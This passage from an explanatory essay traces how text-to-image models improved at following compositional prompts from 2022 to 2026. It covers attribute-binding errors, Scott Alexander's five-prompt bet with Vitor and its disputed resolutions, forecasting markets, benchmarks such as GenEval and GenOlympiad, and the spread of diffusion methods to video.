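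No single measure covers 2021 to 2026, so nobody can show that the overall pace stayed the same. A shift in what was improving fits the evidence better than a general slowdown does. Until mid-2022, the gains were mostly in realism, which anyone can see at a glance. Later gains were mostly in how well the image matched the prompt, which viewers can't judge unless they know what the user asked for.

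## Complicated prompts and the forecasts made in 2022

In June 2022, DALL·E 2 could draw a fox, an astronaut and lipstick in one picture, but it put the lipstick on the astronaut when the prompt said the fox was wearing it. Such a prompt is compositional: it specifies several objects with their own attributes and relations, and the picture must get all of them right. People disagreed publicly that summer about how long the fault would last, and two of them bet on it, so we can check their forecasts.

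### Why attributes landed on the wrong object

Part of the fault came from CLIP, which supplied DALL·E 2's image vectors and Stable Diffusion's text encoder. In tests on synthetic pictures of coloured shapes, described in *Text-to-Image Diffusion Models are Zero-Shot Classifiers* (2023), CLIP accurately recognized which shapes and colours a picture contained but did no better than chance at matching each colour to its shape. Ramesh and colleagues had already seen the consequence in DALL·E 2. When they turned a picture into a CLIP vector and had the decoder redraw it, the decoder often swapped the colours of two objects.

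Stable Diffusion gets a separate vector for every word, which should help, but it made the same mistakes. *Training-Free Structured Diffusion Guidance for Compositional Text-to-Image Synthesis* (2022) traces them to two causes:

- **Contaminated words.** CLIP's text encoder reads from left to right, so each word's vector mixes in the words before it. In "a green bag and a red apple", the vector for "red" already contains some green. The words "a red apple" alone produced a red apple. The vectors for the same words, taken from the longer caption and used with the same starting noise, produced a solid green patch.
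- **Misplaced attention.** The network sometimes matches a region of the picture to the wrong word. In a picture of a bear and a bird, the bear's mouth drew on "bird", and the bear grew something like a beak.

The training pictures also introduce a bias. Lipstick in photographs is nearly always on a human face, so a model that fails to link the lipstick to the right wearer will put it on the astronaut. *Object-Attribute Binding in Text-to-Image Generation* (2024) reports that standard models do well when objects have their most expected attributes and poorly when those attributes are swapped. Captions that name two objects and a colour for each are especially hard, because the same colour goes with many kinds of object. *DALLE-2 is Seeing Double* (2022) documents a related fault, in which one word of the prompt affects two different things in the picture.

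### The first tests of DALL·E 2

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and prominent critic of deep learning, and the computer scientists Ernest Davis and Scott Aaronson tested DALL-E 2 within weeks of its announcement. In *A very preliminary analysis of DALL-E 2* (2022), they tried fourteen captions aimed at suspected weaknesses and generated ten pictures for each. Five captions produced at least one picture that fully matched, but no caption produced ten matching pictures.

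| What the caption asked for | Result |
|---|---|
| A couple in evening dress in a downpour, without umbrellas | 6 of 10 right; 5 of 10 as an oil painting |
| An elephant behind a tree, trunk on one side and back legs on the other | 1 of 10 right |
| A flowered red basketball in front of a blue one with a similar pattern | 1 of 10 right |
| A pear cut into seven pieces, in a ring | 1 of 10 had seven pieces, too many for one pear |
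| Lincoln touching his toes while Washington does chin-ups | None right; no picture had a chin-up |
| An old man talking to his parents | None right; no picture had two older people |

When a caption named two or three objects, DALL·E 2 almost always drew them all, and a requested feature usually appeared somewhere in the picture. Marcus and colleagues called the visual quality stunning. They had expected DALL·E 2 to have trouble with a view from above and with a maple tree in January, but it handled both.

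They pointed out that the right pass mark depends on the use. A graphic artist who picks one picture from ten can judge a system by its best attempt, but a safety-critical system has to be right nearly every time. Much of the later argument was about which standard to apply.

In *Testing Relational Understanding in Text-Guided Image Generation*, Conwell and Ullman (2022) tested how well DALL·E 2 depicts relations. They combined 15 relations, such as "in", "under" and "helping", with 12 objects and characters to make 75 short prompts, and collected 18 pictures for each. They asked 169 participants to mark the pictures that matched the prompt. On average, participants judged that 22% of the pictures matched, with 17% for physical relations and 28% for relations that involve an agent, such as pushing.

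Acceptance rates varied widely between prompts with the same relation. Participants accepted 87% of the pictures for a child touching a bowl but only 11% for a monkey touching an iguana. DALL·E 2 could draw a spoon in a cup but not a cup on a spoon. Conwell and Ullman concluded that many of its successes came from familiar scenes in the training data rather than an understanding of the relation.

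Marcus's *Horse rides astronaut* made a similar argument about Imagen in May 2022. Imagen drew an astronaut riding a horse very well but failed in all four attempts to draw a horse riding an astronaut. Behnam Neyshabur, a Google scientist, then found a wording that worked. Marcus reasoned that the image network could draw the scene, so the fault had to lie in the connection between language and image. He thought the solution was a system that builds the meaning of a sentence from its grammatical structure, which nobody yet knew how to make.

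His explanation of the problem has held up better than his proposed solution. Many of the later gains in prompt following did come from the language side, through better captions, stronger text encoders and prompts expanded by a language model, but none of these methods gives the image model a grammatical analysis of the sentence.

### Alexander's bet with Vitor

Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, thought the problem would go away with "a few months of future research" and a slightly better language model. A commenter called Vitor replied that it was the heart of the matter and "AI-complete", which means as hard as building a machine with general human intelligence. In June 2022 they bet $100 on five prompts:

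1. Stained glass: a woman in a library, a raven on her shoulder, a key in the raven's mouth
2. Oil painting: a man in a factory who is looking at a cat in a top hat
3. Digital art: a child crossing a desert on a llama with a bell on its tail
4. 3D render: an astronaut in space holding a fox that wears lipstick
5. Pixel art: a farmer in a cathedral with a red basketball

On 1 June 2025, they would run each prompt ten times on the best available image model, which Alexander would choose. He would win if, for at least three of the five prompts, at least one of the ten pictures was correct in every detail. The writer Gwern would settle disagreements. Robots could stand in for people because some systems of the time refused to draw humans.

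Alexander claimed victory that September in Astral Codex Ten's *I Won My Three Year AI Progress Bet In Three Months*. A Google employee had run the prompts on Imagen and Parti, which were both unreleased. By Alexander's count, Imagen got three right (the cat, the llama and the basketball), Parti got two and Stable Diffusion got none. He added that Google had announced Imagen before the bet began, so the problem had probably been solved already.

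After readers objected, the data-labelling company Surge AI had ten of its raters judge the pictures. Nine accepted one of the cat pictures. They split evenly on the llama, because the object near its tail looked like a globe to some of them. None thought the robot with the basketball looked like a farmer. Only one of the five prompts passed. Surge AI also asked people to guess the prompts from the pictures, and nobody guessed that the bell was on the llama's tail. Alexander withdrew his claim.

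Marcus (2022), in *Did GoogleAI Just Snooker One of Silicon Valley's Sharpest Minds?*, argued that the test was badly designed because it used too few prompts (five), allowed too many tries at each (ten), and let Alexander report the best of the several systems he tested. Marcus recommended Winoground, a benchmark that pairs captions made of the same words in a different order. People got about 90% of it right, while the models its designers tested did little better than chance. But Winoground tests whether a model can match existing pictures to captions, so it would have measured drawing ability only indirectly.

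The ten tries did help Alexander a great deal. If a system gets a scene right in a share $p$ of its pictures, the chance of at least one success in ten is

$$1 - (1-p)^{10}$$

With $p$ at 20%, the system passes 89% of the time, and at 7% it passes about half the time. Vitor later agreed that taking the best of ten made the task too easy.

The next official check came in January 2024. Chen (2024), in *DALL·E 3 and Midjourney Fail Astral Codex Ten's Image Generation Bet*, reported that five raters had passed DALL·E 3 on two prompts. Nine of its ten cat pictures were right, but only two of its ten farmer pictures were, mostly because the basketballs looked orange. The bell was never on the llama's tail, and no raven had a key. All 50 of Midjourney's pictures failed.

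| Date | System | Prompts passed, out of 5 | Judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2022 | DALL·E 2 | 0 | Alexander |
| September 2022 | Imagen | 3, cut to 1 | Alexander, then Surge AI |
| January 2024 | DALL·E 3 | 2 | Surge AI |
| December 2024 | Imagen 3 | 3 | Alexander |
| 1 June 2025 | ChatGPT 4o | 5 | Alexander and Gwern |

The last two rows come from Alexander's *Now I Really Won That AI Bet* (Astral Codex Ten, July 2025). In December 2024 the llama finally had its bell, but the raven picture was not stained glass and the fox had no lipstick. ChatGPT 4o got all five scenes right on the first try. This is much stronger evidence than the bet required, since a system that draws each scene correctly half the time would get all five right only once in 32 attempts. Gwern agreed that Alexander had won, and attributed the ball's orange look to the picture's yellow tint.

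Alexander dates the model to May 2025, but OpenAI released its image generator on 25 March, so the winning system arrived about 33 months into the 36-month bet. If we accept Alexander's unofficial count for Imagen 3, it took about 30 months. Either way, he was right about the bet but wrong that a few months would be enough.

### What forecasters expected along the way

*In 2023, will an image model win Scott Alexander's bet on compositionality* (2022) opened on the forecasting site Metaculus in December 2022, with Edwin Chen of Surge AI as the judge. The 85 forecasters put the probability at 90%, but the question resolved No. The site doesn't date the 90% forecast, but it is probably the final one, made after DALL·E 3 came out. Alexander reports that prediction markets gave 62% on the same question. Some users were furious at Chen's verdict.

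A common way to score a forecast is the squared difference between the probability and the outcome, with 1 for yes and 0 for no, so lower is better. The Metaculus forecast scored $0.9^2 = 0.81$ and the market forecast 0.38, while a forecast of 50% would have scored 0.25. The forecasters were closer than these scores suggest, since DALL·E 3 needed to pass only one more prompt and two of its fox pictures nearly passed. Chen correctly predicted that a model would win by 2025.

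Other markets leaned the same way. Manifold's *Midjourney can create correct text in images by 12/1/2023* (2023) would resolve Yes if at least 10 of 20 pictures showed a neon sign with the word "Pizza" spelled correctly. When the market opened in March 2023, one in 20 did. It resolved No, and a user cited its price history as an example of the site's bias towards AI. Manifold's *Will OpenAI release an image model better than DALL-E 3 in 2024?* also resolved No, but 4o's image generator came out less than three months later.

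These are only a few questions, and people may be more likely to write markets about things they expect to happen. Still, in every case forecasters expected something to happen by a particular date, and it happened later.

### Did the bet settle the question?

Marcus conceded the bet but rejected the conclusion, arguing in *Scott Alexander's Misleading Victory Lap* (July 2025) that success on five published prompts is a much weaker claim than mastery of compositionality. The prompts had been public for three years, so developers could have trained on them or on similar pictures. 4o failed all four times he asked it for five characters in a row on a stage, including a one-armed person, a bear with three heads and a doctor carrying a bicycle without wheels.

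Training data can't explain everything, though the worry about it is reasonable. Marcus reports that in his informal tests 4o correctly drew a nightclub scene, not among the five prompts, in which a scientist holds a blue frisbee with a red basketball resting on it. Publicity also had not helped with the most famous prompt, a horse riding an astronaut. *Image generation* reports that Marcus gave this prompt to Google's Imagen 4 in June 2025, and it got the scene wrong all four times.

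The best evidence from a critic is in Davis (2025), in *Rerunning experiments on text to image generation with unusual object/body part specifications*. Davis repeated 17 prompts that he and Marcus had first given to DALL·E 2 in autumn 2022, and allowed three tries at each, describing the mistake after every failure. In November 2024, ChatGPT 4o failed on 11 of the 17. In July 2025 it failed on four of them:

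- an airplane with eagle's wings, which kept its ordinary wings as well
- a coffee cup full of holes that still held coffee
- a bicycle with orange pedals, on which one pedal stayed hidden
- a bicycle without wheels, on which the chain was wrong

It also failed on one new prompt, a bicycle with both pedals visible and properly aligned. Both rounds used ChatGPT 4o, but GPT-4o's own image generator replaced DALL·E 3 between them, so the rerun compares two image generators eight months apart. Most of the remaining failures were about how things work, such as a chain being a loop, which captions don't usually mention.

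Alexander asked 4o for a fox in lipstick, with a red basketball under its arm, reading a newspaper with a given headline while a raven sat on its shoulder with a key in its mouth. The picture came out slightly wrong. He compared this to a person who hears a long instruction once and can't remember all of it. He expected the problem to go away once a system could draw one part, check the prompt and then draw the next.

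Alexander and Marcus mainly disagree about whether such failures show a difference in kind between people and AI systems. Alexander thinks that people match deeper patterns than today's systems do, and that the systems will learn to match them too. Marcus thinks the limits are inherent in language models, and he predicted that counterexamples would still be easy to find at the end of 2027.

### Compositional benchmarks up to 2026

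Five prompts are too few to settle that, but larger tests help. The most widely used is GenEval, from 2023. Each of its 553 prompts describes one or two objects, two to four copies of an object, a colour for each of two objects, or a simple position such as "left of". A program finds the objects in the picture and checks them against the prompt.

Kamath, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *GenEval 2*, collected more than 23,000 human judgements to see whether the program's scores were still accurate. It had drifted badly. It marked Gemini 2.5 Flash Image at 75.4% where people gave 93.1%, partly because its object detector had learned from ordinary COCO photographs and missed objects in newer, more varied pictures. These are the human scores:

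| Model | Year | Prompt as written | Prompt expanded first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | 2022 | 42.5% | – |
| Stable Diffusion XL | 2023 | 56.6% | – |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large | 2024 | 77.0% | 92.8% |
| Qwen-Image | 2025 | 92.4% | 94.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Image | 2025 | 93.1% | 96.7% |

Image models have essentially solved the 2022 problem of getting a prompt's details right when the prompt is short, like those in GenEval. Kamath and colleagues then wrote 800 harder prompts with 3 to 10 details each, such as one asking for seven purple flamingos playing with a green sheep behind five metal croissants. The best model got every detail right on only 35.8% of them.

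Much of the gap comes from multiplying probabilities. If a system gets each detail right 90% of the time, and the errors are independent, it gets all of three details right in 73% of pictures and all of ten in only 35%. At 98% per detail, it does so in 94% and 82%. Alexander's raven prompt has about seven details. A system would draw it correctly in 8% of pictures at 70% per detail, 48% at 90% and 87% at 98%. Steady improvement on single details can therefore look like years of failure followed by sudden success.

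*GenOlympiad* (Hu, Bell and Zheng, 2026) tests the current limits of image generation with 801 prompts chosen to be as hard as possible. One asks for a compass whose needle points at the setting sun, and another for 23 dice that add up to 131. A vision-language model marks the relevant objects in each picture, and a program checks counts, angles and sums. The strict score is the share of tasks in which the image meets every hard requirement.

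| System | Strict score, out of 100 |
|---|---|
| GPT-Image-1 | 5.2 |
| GPT-Image-1.5 | 6.0 |
| GPT-Image-2 | 10.2 |
| GPT-Image-2.5 | 14.9 |
| GPT-Image-2.5, prompts rewritten by GPT-5.6 Sol | 33.0 |
| Nano Banana Pro (Google) | 23.9 |
| FLUX.2 dev (open weights) | 3.5 |
| GPT-6 Astra, drawing with code | 40.5 |

4o's image generator won Alexander's bet, and GPT-Image-1, the version OpenAI sells to developers, scores about 5 here. OpenAI's score has nearly tripled since GPT-Image-1. FLUX.2 dev, an open model, does no better than its 2024 predecessor, FLUX.1 dev.

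The most surprising result is in the last row. GPT-6 Astra, a language model that writes a program to draw the picture, beat every dedicated image generator, though its pictures look worse. Code can place exactly 23 dice because a loop runs 23 times. Rewriting the prompt helped for a similar reason. On tasks that need a calculation, GPT-Image-2.5 went from 6.5 to 55.8 when a language model worked out the answer first. On spatial and 3D tasks, rewriting lowered its score from 18.4 to 12.5, so a better description does not always lead to a better layout. Alexander's guess that planning would help seems right for some kinds of prompt and not for others.

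Hu and colleagues selected for difficulty in GenOlympiad, so low scores on it don't mean that the systems are poor in ordinary use. The scores do support the first part of Marcus's prediction, since counterexamples were easy to find in late 2026. *Structural Self-Teaching for Compositional Generation in Unified Multimodal Models* (November 2026) still lists missing objects, swapped attributes, wrong counts and broken spatial relations as failures of strong generators.

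Researchers disagree about the cause. In *Right Looks, Wrong Reasons*, Vatsa, Bharati and Singh survey tests of negation, counting and spatial relations, and find that models that can handle each one separately fail when a prompt combines them. They blame training captions that almost never mention what is absent, metrics that reward plausible pictures, and attention, which they consider unsuited to discrete logic. Their explanation about attention is hard to reconcile with the progress described above, since the systems that improved most still use it.

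Training can also improve prompt following without changing the image-generating network. In *Draw and Tell*, Khan, Chen and Song (2026) trained small open models to write a description of each picture while generating it, then turned off the writing after training. Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium's score on GenEval, an automatic benchmark, rose from 68.4 to 74.3. The same training without the descriptions reached 73.4, so most of the gain came from the extra training pictures.

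### Irpan's forecast and the spread to video

In October 2022 Irpan placed image generation about a third of the way up the usual S-shaped curve of a technology's development. He expected at least two more years of obvious improvements. Diffusion was a new method that was not specific to images, and many people would now try it on their own problems. He pointed to early systems for audio, 3D objects and video, and thought such work would reach the wider public in a year or two.

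The two years was an underestimate. DALL·E 3 followed in 2023, Stable Diffusion 3 and FLUX in 2024 and GPT-4o's image generator in 2025, and each was clearly better than what came before. The "third of the way" is harder to check because the curve has no scale. Stable Diffusion 2.1, released two months after Irpan's post, already scored 42.5% in GenEval's human evaluation, while even 2026 systems score near the bottom on GenOlympiad.

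He was also right about the spread, most clearly in video:

- **September and October 2022:** Meta and Google present Make-A-Video and Imagen Video, which produce clips a few seconds long. Neither company releases its system.
- **June 2023:** Runway opens Gen-2, which makes video from a written prompt, to the public.
- **February 2024:** OpenAI previews Sora with clips of up to a minute, and releases it in December.
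- **June 2024:** Luma AI launches Dream Machine, and Kuaishou opens Kling to users outside China.
- **May 2025:** Google's Veo 3 generates speech and sound along with the picture.
- **February 2026:** ByteDance releases Seedance 2.0, with 15-second clips realistic enough that the Motion Picture Association accuses it of copyright infringement.
- **July 2026:** Seedance 2.5 makes 30-second clips, with a trial mode for up to three minutes, and can change one part of a scene without redrawing the rest.

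Audio generation also advanced quickly. Stability AI released Stable Audio, a latent diffusion model for music, in September 2023. Progress in 3D was less visible to the public, which fits Irpan's caveat that results depend on how much human-made material is online. People have uploaded billions of photographs and videos but far fewer 3D models.

Irpan was more doubtful about training models on the output of other models. He noted that OpenAI's speech-recognition system Whisper did better without machine-written transcripts, and he was not convinced that models of the time could learn well from their own output. A version of this approach worked in image generation within a year, when OpenAI trained DALL·E 3 mostly on captions written by another model.

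Forecasts about how good the pictures would look, and how widely the method would spread, mostly came true on time or early. Few people had put numbers on visual quality in advance, so the evidence for surprise is mainly what people said afterwards. Even Marcus wrote in May 2022 that a hardened skeptic could not help being amazed. Forecasts about getting every detail right came true late, and the task in Alexander's bet took almost the full three years. One reason is that a picture with one wrong detail can still look good but fails a test that requires every detail to be right.

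AI video shows the same gap. In a 2025 test of ten video generators on twelve kinds of physical law, every system averaged below 0.60 out of 1 in every category, and more detailed prompts did not remove the errors. A feature film made from a prompt would have to be both visually convincing and accurate for two hours. Accrue's *Manifold Creator* lists Alexander's prediction market on whether AI will be able to make a full, high-quality film from a prompt by early 2028, and its traders put the chance at 32%.
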